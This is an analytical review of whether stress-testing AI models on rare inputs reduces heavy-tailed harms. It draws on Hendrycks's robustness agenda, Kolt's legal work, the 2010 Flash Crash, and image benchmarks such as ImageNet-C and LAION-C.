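For a self-driving car, the hazard might be a misleading sign. Exposure is how often the car has to rely on its reading of such a sign, and vulnerability is how likely it is to misread it. Better robustness lowers vulnerability, and an anomaly detector lowers exposure, for instance by making the car slow down and ask for help. The detector only has to detect that something is odd, without interpreting the sign, so it seems better suited to events nobody has foreseen.

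However, the 2021 agenda reported that detectors for large-scale images still could not reliably identify random noise as anomalous if they had not seen that noise before. The *Pragmatic AI Safety* post argues that detecting a rogue model is useless if the model is already unstoppable, and doubts that even a superintelligence could detect every black swan as soon as it began to emerge.

The post's rule against research that makes models generally more capable may be another reason long-tail robustness disappeared as a separate area. A model that handles unusual situations better is often more capable in general. The post says that adversarial examples written by people seemed to improve the general abilities of language models, which counts against that kind of work under its rule.

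### From model errors to harm across society

Over the next few years, "black swan" came to cover much more than a model's errors. The *Pragmatic AI Safety* post uses "extremistan", Taleb's term for settings in which a few extremes dominate, to discuss whether the smartest AI system could overpower all the others. The concern there is a heavy-tailed distribution of power among AI systems, rather than how a model handles unusual inputs.

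In his textbook, Hendrycks discusses black swans in the chapter on safety engineering, separately from the section on the robustness of individual models. His examples of possible AI tail events include someone using AI to develop a biological weapon and an AI hacking a bank and wiping its financial records. He says a system may be prone to such events if one part can quickly affect many others, if it is complex, or if it is too new for its rare failures to have shown up yet. He thinks AI and the society around it have all these features.

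He also uses heavy tails to argue against waiting for more observations before acting, which he calls the delay fallacy. More observations usually improve a decision when tails are thin, and no single event can do too much damage in the meantime. But with heavy tails, most new observations are of ordinary events and provide little information about the extremes, so waiting mainly prolongs the time spent unprepared. His example is governments that ignored warnings about pandemics and then all tried to buy protective equipment at once.

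The argument is strong for cheap precautions such as storing masks, which are useful in many different pandemics. It is a weaker guide to AI research, where it is unclear which of many possible projects would help. Heavy tails are a reason to prepare early, but they don't show that robustness research is the best preparation.

*Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024), a law article, extends the term further, to large-scale harms to society from the widespread use of unsafe AI. It cites both the 2021 agenda and Dietterich's discussion of unknown unknowns, but its own examples include crop failures caused by farming systems, new chemical weapons, and chatbots that influence elections or gradually change people's values. Kolt argues that such harms arise from the way AI systems interact with organisations, culture and regulation, not from any single piece of technology.

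Kolt expands the agenda's brief remark about incentives into an account of market failure. Suppose a programming assistant writes code with security holes. The users of the finished software suffer most, and they may never have heard of the assistant. They will struggle to prove that the assistant's developer was responsible, each may have lost too little to sue, and their combined losses could be more than any company can pay. The developer therefore bears only a fraction of the cost. Developers might neglect even a foreseeable disaster for this reason, so the argument does not depend on the disaster being a black swan.

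He wants regulators to anticipate large-scale harm, use a range of independent strategies, choose methods that still work as AI spreads, experiment with new rules, and give more weight to worst cases when comparing costs and benefits. Under one proposal, regulators would pay people to find faults in high-risk AI systems, then plant some faults themselves to see whether anyone caught them. This stress test would measure how well the reward scheme worked, unlike the agenda's, which concerns how well a model copes with rare inputs.

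Not all of Kolt's examples are tail events, let alone black swans. Political polarisation, for example, could build up through millions of small effects without any extreme event. Any harm he describes in a law article is also at least a known unknown to his readers. His broader use of "black swan" helps in asking who is responsible for preventing a disaster, but it provides little support for testing models on unusual inputs.

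### The argument as five premises

These writers don't set out the case for stress-testing step by step, but it seems to need five premises:

1. Losses from AI systems are heavy-tailed, so a few extreme events account for much of the expected harm.
2. Rare inputs cause a large share of those extreme losses.
3. Models often fail on rare inputs, even when they do well on ordinary ones.
4. Stress tests reveal these failures and help developers reduce them.
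5. The improvement carries over to events that nobody tested.

If the first premise is false, stress tests may still be worthwhile, but not because a few disasters dominate the total. If the fifth premise is false, stress tests protect only against the kinds of events that testers thought of, which by definition exclude strict black swans.

An example with made-up numbers shows how the premises combine. Suppose extreme events account for 60% of the expected harm from some group of systems, and rare inputs cause half of that, or 30% of the total. Suppose also that developers use stress tests to prevent 40% of the losses from the kinds of input they test. If the tested kinds account for a quarter of the rare-input losses and the improvement doesn't carry over to other kinds, total expected harm falls by 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.40, or 3%. If the improvement carries over fully, total expected harm falls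 by 0.30 × 0.40, or 12%. The tests are worth having either way, but three-quarters of the possible benefit depends on the improvement carrying over, which is the fifth premise.

Establishing the first premise requires data on losses that AI systems have caused. Power laws for wars or share prices are not enough, and Hendrycks's warning signs make a heavy tail plausible but don't measure it. Records of AI incidents are more relevant but incomplete. Kolt notes that a database covers incidents involving deployed systems, but there is no equivalent for incidents during research and development.

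The best test of the second premise would be a count of the largest losses by cause. Kolt describes one case that counts against it, in which researchers repurposed a drug-discovery system and had it design the nerve agent VX and many other known chemical weapons in less than six hours. Any resulting disaster would have come from someone's intentions, not from a model failing on an unusual input. A more reliable system might even have been more dangerous. The premise is more convincing for systems that act on their own in places where unusual situations are also hazardous.

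When the agenda appeared, the third premise had the most support, from the driving systems, the digit classifiers and the anomaly detectors. Some later evidence also supports it. Kolt cites a 2022 review in which Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the agenda, found that capabilities had advanced much faster than forecasters expected and robustness somewhat slower. These findings cover models from 2022 or earlier, so only tests of current models can show how large the gap is now.

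The fourth premise makes two claims. The first is easier to support, because a harsh enough test will nearly always reveal some failures. But fixing those failures can make a model worse in other ways. The *Pragmatic AI Safety* post reports that training image models to resist adversaries greatly reduced their accuracy on ordinary images. If fixing the failures found by stress tests had the same effect, developers would have to weigh a reduction in rare failures against an increase in common ones. Which matters more would depend on the first two premises.

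There is more reason to doubt the fifth premise. According to the same post, most adversarial research used particular kinds of changes to images and neglected unforeseen attacks, and little knowledge seemed to have passed between research on images and research on text. The survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) matches specific causes of distribution shift with specific safety problems, and finds that methods for one can often be used for the other. This is encouraging for problems that share a cause, but it gives no reason to expect that a method for one cause will work on another. More direct evidence comes from experiments that train models to handle some kinds of shift and then test them on other kinds.

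## Are the harms caused by AI systems heavy-tailed?

Nobody appears to have published a tail exponent for the losses AI systems cause. The case for the first premise, that these losses are heavy-tailed, therefore depends on mechanisms that produce heavy tails elsewhere and on a few well-documented events. One of these events, the Flash Crash of 2010, also helps test the second premise, that rare inputs cause a large share of the extreme losses.

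### How a small failure can cause a large loss

In a cascade, one failure sets off others. Suppose each failure causes m more on average. The first failure leads to m others, those lead to m², and so on. If m is below 1, the expected total is

1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m).

If each failure causes m further failures on average, a single initial failure leads to an average total of 2 failures at m = 0.5, 10 at m = 0.9 and 100 at m = 0.99. In the simplest models, the total at m = 1 follows a power law with a tail exponent of 0.5, so its average is infinite. Connecting systems more closely can therefore make disasters much larger even if every component is as reliable as before.

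Damage can also compound. Suppose a fault's damage doubles every hour, and each hour there is a 50% chance that somebody stops it. The chance that the damage doubles at least once is 1/2, and the chance that it doubles at least twice is 1/4. Doubling the size of a loss therefore halves the chance of reaching it, which means a tail exponent of 1. If the chance of stopping the fault is 75% an hour, the exponent rises to 2, which means a thinner tail. The tail is heavier when the damage grows faster or people take longer to catch the fault. If the damage grew by a fixed amount each hour instead of doubling, the tail would be thin.

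A third mechanism is shared mistakes, such as every car running one model misreading the same new sign. These can produce a disaster without raising the average harm. Suppose 10,000 people each have a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer to the same question. If their errors are independent, about 100 people get one, and the number almost never exceeds 150. If they all rely on one model that always gives the same answer, there is a 99% chance that nobody is harmed and a 1% chance that all 10,000 are, so the average is still 100.

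Using models from different companies helps only if those models make different mistakes. One way to check is to measure how often two models give the same answer on multiple-choice questions they both get wrong. With four options, two models that chose a wrong answer at random would agree a third of the time. The further the actual rate is above a third, the less protection a second model provides.

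The number of users limits the harm from a shared error, but that number varies enormously between products. Hendrycks notes that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months. A flaw that harmed one user in 1,000 would affect 100,000 people at that scale, but only one person in a product with 1,000 users. The harm from the same flaw could therefore be heavy-tailed across products because their popularity is heavy-tailed.

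### Which uses of AI have these features?

Of the warning signs Hendrycks lists, only close connection points to a heavy tail, because it lets a single event trigger a cascade. He links complexity and novelty to black swans, but a new and complicated system need not have heavy-tailed losses.

How far an error can spread differs between uses of AI, as these rough judgements suggest.

| Use | Can one error spread? | What limits the loss? |
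|---|---|---|
| Tagging holiday photos | Barely, since a wrong label usually affects one album | The low cost of a wrong label |
| Driving cars | Not far from one car, but a whole fleet may share the error | The number of people nearby and how soon the operator stops the fleet |
| Writing software | Yes, if many companies reuse the faulty code | How widely they use it and how soon someone finds the fault |
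| Trading shares | Yes, because each trade changes the prices that other systems react to | Trading halts and the money that firms have at stake |

The same image recogniser could be in the first row or the second, so whether the harms are heavy-tailed depends more on how the model is used and what it is connected to than on the model itself. Hendrycks warns that one agent's mistake could trigger harmful decisions by other agents, for example ones that control weapons. This is plausible where agents act on each other's outputs without waiting for a person, but requiring them to wait would weaken the cascade.

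### What happened in the Flash Crash

The main account of the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Investors were already worried that day about European government debt. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones index had fallen by about 2.5%. Orders to buy E-minis, which are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion.

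At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company, but according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed. Its algorithm targeted sales equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and finished in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale on this scale, the company had combined manual trading with several algorithms that also considered price and time, and had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

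High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell very quickly, probably bought the first contracts. They built up a holding of about 3,300, then sold around 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. They were constantly buying and reselling, so they traded nearly 140,000 contracts in those minutes. The higher volume made the fund's algorithm sell faster. For a minute with 100,000 trades, it was set to sell about 9,000 contracts. If traders passed the same contracts around until the volume doubled, it was set to sell 18,000, even though no new investor had arrived to buy them.

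*Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process* (2013) models this feedback. Traders who had bought E-minis hedged by selling a fraction 1 − q of the equivalent amount in shares, and in the model each round of trading adds (1 − q)² times as much futures volume as the one before. If q is 0.1, this is a cascade with m = 0.81, because each round adds 81% of the previous round's volume. The extra volume could then reach several times the original order.

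Other traders bought the cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 E-minis but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell another 1.7% in about 15 seconds. Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise, even though the fund's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51.

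Individual shares had a second crisis as the E-mini recovered. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell shares had systems that paused automatically after sudden price moves. Some of these firms then offered worse prices, and a significant number left the market. Orders to sell at any price were matched with placeholder bids as low as a penny, which firms had posted only because a rule required them to always quote a price. Accenture's shares, for example, fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash*).

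The Dow lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. Hendrycks and colleagues put the loss in share value at a trillion dollars, while Aldrich and colleagues write that hundreds of billions vanished and quickly reappeared. Both figures greatly overstate the lasting loss, since most investors did not sell during those minutes. According to the official report, over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. The exchanges and an industry regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price, but someone who had sold at half the normal price still had to bear the loss.

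The main share indices closed about 3% lower than the day before, so daily closing prices would show a bad day but not a crash. The shape of a loss distribution can therefore depend on whether researchers measure losses by the minute or by the day, and whether they count losses that people later recover.

### How far was automation the cause?

CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in *Crash Cart*, a statement on the report, that there was "no one culprit". According to the regulators' figures, however, the fund's algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, while longer-term investors as a whole sold about 30,000 more than they bought. Without the algorithm, and if nobody else had acted differently, longer-term investors would not have sold more than they bought.

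Aldrich and colleagues examined E-mini orders to the millisecond and agree that the large sale and the unsettled market are enough to explain the crash. They doubt the US government's claim that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, helped to cause it by placing large orders he did not intend to complete. They found that orders as far from the current price as his had little or no effect on later prices. But they could not rule out that some algorithms had reacted to his orders, because only the trading firms could inspect those algorithms and the day's trading cannot be repeated.

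Automated traders may have behaved as usual during the crash. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used records of every E-mini trade to compare 6 May with the three days before. The relationship between price changes and high-frequency traders' holdings did not change when the price collapsed, though it did change for slower market makers. Over the four days, the combined net holdings of the two groups never exceeded 6,000 contracts, far fewer than the 75,000 for sale.

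Hendrycks and colleagues describe automated systems that "unexpectedly overreacted to market aberrations", but these results don't fit that description well. The fund's algorithm followed its instructions exactly, and the high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern. People at the fund had also chosen an algorithm that ignored price. Automation made the sale much faster and fed the loop of resales, but a sale too large for the available buyers could also overwhelm human traders.

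A breakdown in the links between markets may have made the crash worse. In *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) found suggestive evidence that traders stopped evening out prices between markets, leaving the seller to rely on buyers in the market where it was trading. Aldrich and colleagues also found that reports of some share trades were delayed by up to 90 seconds. They could not tell whether the delay helped cause the crash or was a symptom of it, and the regulators did not consider delayed data the main cause.

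### Would more robust models have prevented it?

Better handling of unusual inputs would probably not have prevented the first crisis. The fund's algorithm had the correct trading volume but treated high volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers, when traders were largely selling the same contracts to one another. A test on recorded market data might have missed this, because the algorithm's sales could not have changed the recorded volume. Finding the flaw would have required a simulation where other traders responded to the algorithm, or an engineer who asked what would happen if they did. Setting a minimum price for the algorithm's sales would have been a simple remedy.

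Robustness could have helped more in the second crisis. When their systems paused, trading firms had to work out whether their data were wrong and whether their software could handle the volume. Some told regulators they feared a disaster that they did not yet know about and that their strategies "were not designed to handle". Systems that could tell a brief shortage of buyers from real bad news might have kept trading, which would have given sellers better prices than a penny. The firms would also have needed enough money to absorb the losses if the systems had been wrong.

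The firms' pauses complicate the case for having models stop whenever they meet something strange. Stopping was sensible for a single firm, but when many firms stopped at once, almost nobody was left to buy. Different companies had written these systems, so models can fail together without sharing code. The five-second pause in the E-mini, by contrast, applied to everyone at the same time and seems to have helped, since buyers could return before any more sales took place.

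Most of the remedies were changes to the market. Regulators introduced a rule that paused trading for five minutes in any covered share whose price had moved 10% within five minutes. *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, by SIFMA, a US securities industry association, adds that the SEC banned the placeholder quotes in November 2010 and later blocked trades outside a set price band. These rules limit the damage whether the cause is a faulty model, a careless person or two sound systems that interact badly.

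### What can records of losses show?

The Flash Crash shows that automated systems can take part in a cascade, but estimating how often cascades happen and how large they usually become would require a record of many losses measured in the same way.

Cyber incidents offer a rough comparison. Sornette's exponent of 0.7 for the number of victims in identity thefts indicates a very heavy tail, which arises because a single break-in can expose a hundred records or a hundred million. An AI service that stores conversations or has access to many customers' accounts could fail in the same way. But the number of victims is an imperfect measure of cost, since many people whose details are stolen never lose any money. The comparison is also of little use for a medical model that advises one patient at a time.

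AI incident databases are more directly relevant, but it is hard to estimate the tail from them. Some incidents involve deaths and others involve lost money or damaged reputations, and there is no agreed way to put these on one scale. Journalists are also more likely to report large harms than small ones, which makes the tail look heavier than it is. If the chance of a report were proportional to the size of the loss raised to the power 0.3, a true tail exponent of 1.5 would look like 1.2.

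The tail exponent is also hard to estimate from a small number of incidents. The standard error of the usual estimate is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of losses in the tail. With 50 large losses and an estimate of 1.1, the 95% range is about 0.8 to 1.4, so researchers could not tell whether the exponent was above 1, as a finite average requires. With 1,000 large losses, the range would narrow to about 1.03 to 1.17. But AI systems and their uses change so quickly that losses from several years ago may be of little use for predicting future ones.

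The first premise is therefore plausible for closely connected uses such as trading and doubtful for isolated ones such as photo tagging. No one has measured whether it holds for AI as a whole.

### Do rare inputs cause the large losses?

A common error can do more harm in total than a rare one. For example, if a translation service handles a billion requests a year and makes a mistake in 1% of ordinary requests, at an average cost of 10 cents, those mistakes cost $1 million in total. If one request in a million is very unusual and the service gets half of those wrong, it has 500 such failures a year, and each would have to cost $2,000 on average to do as much harm. Rare inputs matter most when the cost of a failure rises faster than the inputs become rarer.

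The Flash Crash gives the second premise only partial support. The fund's sale was unusual, but the official report counts two single-day sales at least as large in the previous 12 months, one of them by the same fund. Investors had also been through nervous days before. The combination of a huge sale, few buyers and an algorithm that ignored price was rare. If that combination counts as a rare input, the crash supports the premise, but testers would then need to cover combinations of familiar conditions as well as strange individual inputs.

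Extreme inputs don't always cause a crash either. Aldrich and colleagues compare the crash of 6 May 2010 with 9 August 2011, when the Chicago exchange handled more messages than on any previous day. Investors were again under stress, and E-mini prices followed a similar path during the same hour of the afternoon, but without the sudden collapse and rebound. New safeguards were in place by then and may have prevented a crash.

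A proper test would compare serious accidents with ordinary operation. Finding unusual inputs in 30% of serious accidents but only 3% of otherwise similar journeys would be good evidence of a link, though not proof of a cause. If the rate were 30% in both, the unusual inputs probably didn't make the accidents serious. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends test data that would help with this comparison. Developers would divide a task into scenarios, state how severe the harm could be in each, and train the model to keep the risk acceptable even if the mix of scenarios changed. Few public data sets exist for safety-critical uses, according to the report.

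The two premises are strongest in different domains. Driving has many dangerous rare inputs, but a single crash has a limited number of victims. Trading losses can spread much further, but the best-studied case was caused more by how systems interacted than by a model misreading a strange input. Both premises hold most clearly when many copies of a model face the same unfamiliar hazard at once.

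## What do robustness benchmarks measure, and does a good score carry over to new conditions?

Stress tests prevent large losses from rare inputs only if a model that learns to pass them also performs better in conditions outside the test. Most of the evidence on this comes from image recognition, because researchers can alter a photograph in a controlled way without changing what it shows. They can train a model on one kind of alteration, test it on another and count the errors.

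### How ImageNet-C works

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image classifiers, models that name the object in a picture. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a robustness benchmark made by applying 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs kept separate from the training data.

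The 15 corruptions cover noise, blur, weather and digital faults, and most imitate problems that real cameras have. Images get grainy in low light, motion blur appears when the camera moves quickly, and frost forms on a cold lens. Each corruption comes in five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of every photograph.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each model's errors with those of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. For each kind of corruption,

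corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates at the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the five severities).

The average over all 15 kinds is the mean corruption error. AlexNet scores 100%, and lower is better.

Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% of foggy pictures as the fog thickens, and a newer model misclassifies 30, 40, 55, 70 and 85%. The totals are 350 and 280, so the newer model's corruption error for fog is 280/350, or 80%. But the newer model may just be better at recognising objects in any weather, so the relative corruption error first subtracts each model's error rate on clean pictures from its error rate at each fog level. If AlexNet gets 44% of clean pictures wrong and the newer model gets 24% wrong, fog adds 130 points to AlexNet's total and 160 to the newer model's. The relative corruption error is 160/130, or 123%, which means fog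 raises the newer model's error rate more than AlexNet's, even though the newer model still makes fewer mistakes.

Something similar happened with real classifiers. ResNet-50, a popular later design, cut the error rate on clean pictures from AlexNet's 43.5% to 23.9%. Its mean corruption error was 76.7%, but its relative score was 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the apparent progress in robustness came from better accuracy in general. But some larger designs did make real progress, such as ResNeXt-101, which had a relative score of 80.1%.

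The mean corruption error has the same weakness as accuracy when losses are heavy-tailed. It gives each of the 15 corruptions equal weight, regardless of how often each occurs in practice, and it counts mistaking one breed of dog for another the same as an error that could cause an accident. The choice of corruptions matters too. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur, but no rotations and no objects hidden behind others. A classifier could therefore get an excellent score without being tested on tilted or partly hidden stop signs, two of the 2021 agenda's examples.

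Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C to test how models handle corruptions they have not seen before, much as people can cope with a new photo filter. They discouraged researchers from training on its corruptions, so they supplied four others for tuning models before the test. The score is meaningful only if the test corruptions are new to the model.

### Later image benchmarks

Other benchmarks use real photographs instead of artificial corruptions. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. This makes the test hard for models like ResNet-50, but a model with a different design may do much better on the same photographs.

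*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos, sculptures and other renditions of 200 kinds of ImageNet object. ImageNet's collectors had asked for photographs only, so a classifier trained only on ImageNet would have seen few renditions.

WILDS (Koh and colleagues, 2021) draws its distribution shifts from real-world tasks. It covers many kinds of shift, but *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2023) notes that the size of each shift is largely fixed. A model's score on such a benchmark gives little indication of how the model would perform if the same shift were larger.

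### Training on one distortion and testing on another

The most direct test of carry-over is to train a model on one distortion and test it on others. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe two early studies of this kind, both with discouraging results. In 2016, Vasiljevic and colleagues gave classifiers extra training on blurred images and found that training on one type of blur was not enough for them to handle other types. Training on several types could make performance slightly worse. In 2017, Geirhos and colleagues compared networks with people on noisy and stretched images and found that training on particular corruptions did not generalise.

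Robustness to one kind of change occasionally carries over to others. Adversarial logit pairing is a training method meant to protect classifiers from attackers who make tiny changes to images. Researchers soon found ways around it, but it also made one classifier more stable under noise, blur, weather effects and digital changes that it was not designed for. That classifier changed its answer 41% less often on sequences of slightly altered pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich add that methods rarely generalise this well.

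Many other successes may depend on training data that resembles the test data. Developers often add edited copies of photographs to their training data, and some edits greatly improve ImageNet-C scores. According to *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), Mintun and colleagues found in 2021 that these edits worked well only because they resembled ImageNet-C's corruptions. The rule against training on the test corruptions doesn't prevent this, because two edits can have different names and still produce similar pictures.

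### From artificial corruptions to real changes

Real changes are harder to study because several things usually change at once. *The Many Faces of Robustness* addresses this partly with Google Street View pictures of shopfronts. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise 20 types of business from pictures taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019 with a new camera system. They then changed the country, year or camera, one at a time.

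The table gives the percentage of pictures that a ResNet-50 classifier got wrong with each of several ways of augmenting its training data. Speckle noise makes each pixel randomly lighter or darker, and style transfer repaints photographs in the style of artworks. AugMix combines simple edits at random, such as shifting the picture or reducing the number of colours. DeepAugment scrambles parts of an image-processing network and then passes photographs through it.

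| Added to training | ImageNet photographs | Renditions | North American shopfronts | French shopfronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.9 | 63.9 | 27.2 | 56.7 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 28.5 | 57.4 |
| Style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 29.9 | 59.3 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 26.6 | 55.4 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 30.5 | 59.1 |

On renditions, three of the four methods cut the error rate by at least five percentage points, and AugMix and DeepAugment together brought it down to 53.2%. On French shopfronts, only AugMix lowered the error rate, by 1.3 points. The change of camera or year made little difference even without augmentation, with error rates of 28.6% for the old camera and 27.7% for pictures from 2017.

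The researchers suggest that the augmentations mainly stop classifiers from relying on surface texture. That would help them recognize a painting of a dog, whose texture differs from a photograph's, but not a French pharmacy, which differs in design. Style transfer may also help because it makes training photographs look like artworks, and the renditions include paintings.

They also collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. Every method that improved scores on ImageNet-C also helped with these, which is good evidence that artificial blur can stand in for real blur. But no method they tested helped with every shift. Self-attention, a technique that helps a model relate distant parts of a picture, helped with corruptions and real blur but not with renditions.

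In the earlier example, which used made-up numbers, stress tests reduced total expected harm by 3% if their benefit did not carry over to untested inputs and by 12% if it carried over fully. The combined augmentations removed about 17% of the errors on renditions, and AugMix removed about 2% of those on French shopfronts. If stress tests reduced losses from untested inputs by 17%, total expected harm would fall by about 7%. If they reduced those losses by 2%, it would fall by about 3.5%, hardly more than with no carry-over. The value of the tests therefore depends heavily on which untested change occurs.

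### Does robustness just follow accuracy?

Perhaps models that do better on ordinary data also do better on unfamiliar data, so developers do not need special robustness methods. Taori and colleagues argued for this view in 2020, using a second test set that other researchers had collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, although a later analysis put the drop at only 3.6 points after correcting for bias in how the photographs were selected. According to *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Taori and colleagues concluded that augmenting the training data did not significantly improve robustness to natural changes like this one, but that better ordinary accuracy and more training data did help.

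*The Many Faces of Robustness* disputes this as a general rule. DeepAugment barely changed accuracy on ordinary photographs, yet it cut the error rate on renditions by six points. But one of the paper's results supports Taori and colleagues. In a test on photographs of clothing, the researchers changed the garment's size, the viewpoint, the zoom and how much of the garment was hidden. ResNet-50 scored 77.6 under the original conditions and 55.1 on average under the changed ones. Training on about ten times as much labelled data raised the scores to 80.8 and 58.3, but the gap stayed at 22.5 points. No other method did much better.

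The two sides were partly studying different changes. Repeating ImageNet's collection procedure produces only a subtle shift, and a model seems to need mostly general skill to handle it. Renditions remove a cue that classifiers relied on, so a method that trains them to use other cues can help a great deal. For a developer who doesn't know what will change, higher ordinary accuracy is the safer choice because it helped in both cases.

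More training data can improve a robustness score just by including examples of the test conditions. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, training a large classifier on about a billion Instagram pictures reduced its error rate on ImageNet-R, a test set of renditions such as paintings and cartoons, from 57.5% to 24.2%. But Instagram is full of such images, so the classifier had probably seen many of them during training. The researchers could not check the pictures, so they could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for this classifier.

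### When conditions get slightly worse

A model can also fail when a distortion it was trained on becomes stronger. Li, Hong and colleagues added noise to pictures of handwritten digits at ten increasing levels. They trained models on clean pictures and pictures with the faintest noise, using standard training and more than 20 methods meant to help models generalise, then tested them at every level.

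With standard training, the small networks that did best at level 4 identified 77.8% of digits at that level, 47.7% at level 5 and 26.5% at level 6. Guessing would score about 10%. ResNet-50, a much larger network, was more accurate, but its score also fell quickly, from 97.4% at level 4 to 84.0% at level 5 and 54.8% at level 6. The special training methods did not prevent these drops. With one of them, ResNet-50 lost half its accuracy between levels 4 and 5.

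The models that did best under mild noise were often among the worse ones under strong noise. Li, Hong and colleagues found that a model with standard training relied on small local details, which noise easily destroys, while a model from another method relied more on the overall shape of the digit. Both were highly accurate on clean digits, so an ordinary test would not have shown which would fail.

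Heavy-tailed risks are hard to test for because severe conditions are usually rare in real data, which leaves developers with mostly mild examples to test on. ImageNet-C tests five levels of image corruption but averages the results, so its overall score can hide a sudden drop in performance as severity increases. Reporting each level separately would reveal a drop within the tested range, but not what happens beyond it. Taleb makes the same complaint about stress tests in banking.

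### Why ImageNet-C became too familiar

Models now learn from huge collections of web pictures, such as LAION. Li, Klein and colleagues searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather effects and compression faults. The corruptions are therefore no longer out-of-distribution for models trained on such collections, even when developers follow the rule against training on the benchmark's own images.

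Other researchers had found the same problem in test sets that change the style of pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues cite work from 2023 and 2024 by Mayilvahanan and colleagues showing that these test sets overlap with a LAION collection of 400 million pictures. A model may therefore score well on sketches or paintings because it has learned from sketches and paintings, and might still fail on a style it had never seen.

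### How LAION-C tests unfamiliar distortions

Li, Klein and colleagues therefore designed six distortions strange enough to be rare even on the web. They applied each distortion at five intensities to 273 photographs from each of 16 broad categories, such as boats, dogs and chairs, producing about 131,000 test pictures.

Three kinds of evidence suggested that these pictures were less familiar than ImageNet-C. The web search had found close matches for ImageNet-C's corruptions. Models also performed worse on the new pictures. The researchers then used a trained network to extract features from each set of pictures and measured the statistical distance between the sets. The new pictures were about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

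The distance is the most useful of the three. Difficulty is weak evidence, because a distortion can be hard simply because it destroys information, and the researchers chose distortions partly because models struggled with them. The distance shows only that LAION-C resembles LAION less than ImageNet-C does, and there is no agreed threshold for calling an image out-of-distribution.

The researchers tested 58 vision models, two general-purpose models from 2024 (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and 19 university students, who sat in a darkened booth. In each trial, a student saw a distorted picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click one of 16 icons. The students practised on other distortions first so that they would not get used to the ones in the test, and they earned a bonus for high scores. They completed 11,400 trials in all.

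The table compares the students to the model with the highest overall score, a large network called EVA-G. Scores are the percentage of pictures identified correctly, averaged over all five intensities. Guessing would score about 6%.

| Distortion | What it does to the picture | Best model overall | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a small photograph of similar colour | 48.8 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
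| Vertical lines | Redraws it in short, bent vertical strokes | 53.6 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and misaligns the colours | 70.8 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of squares in a checkerboard pattern | 97.2 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with overlapping circles, squares and stars | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | Scatters fragments of other photographs over it | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
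| All six | | 67.5 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

Each student saw only two distortions, so the best overall human score combines results from several people. One model still beat this composite by 12 points. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, both above the average person's score. An older ResNet-50 scored only 19.9%.

Li, Klein and colleagues describe this as a shift from people outperforming models to the best models matching or outperforming the best people. But EVA-G's overall lead came entirely from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. The best person beat EVA-G on the three distortions that break up the whole picture, although another model narrowly beat the best person on vertical lines. At the highest intensity of vertical lines, people beat every model.

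To check that the pictures still contained enough information, the researchers trained one large model on the distortions, using more than 336,000 other pictures. Its score rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines. They warn against using LAION-C for training in this way, because the distortions would then no longer be new to the model.

### Were the models robust or just experienced?

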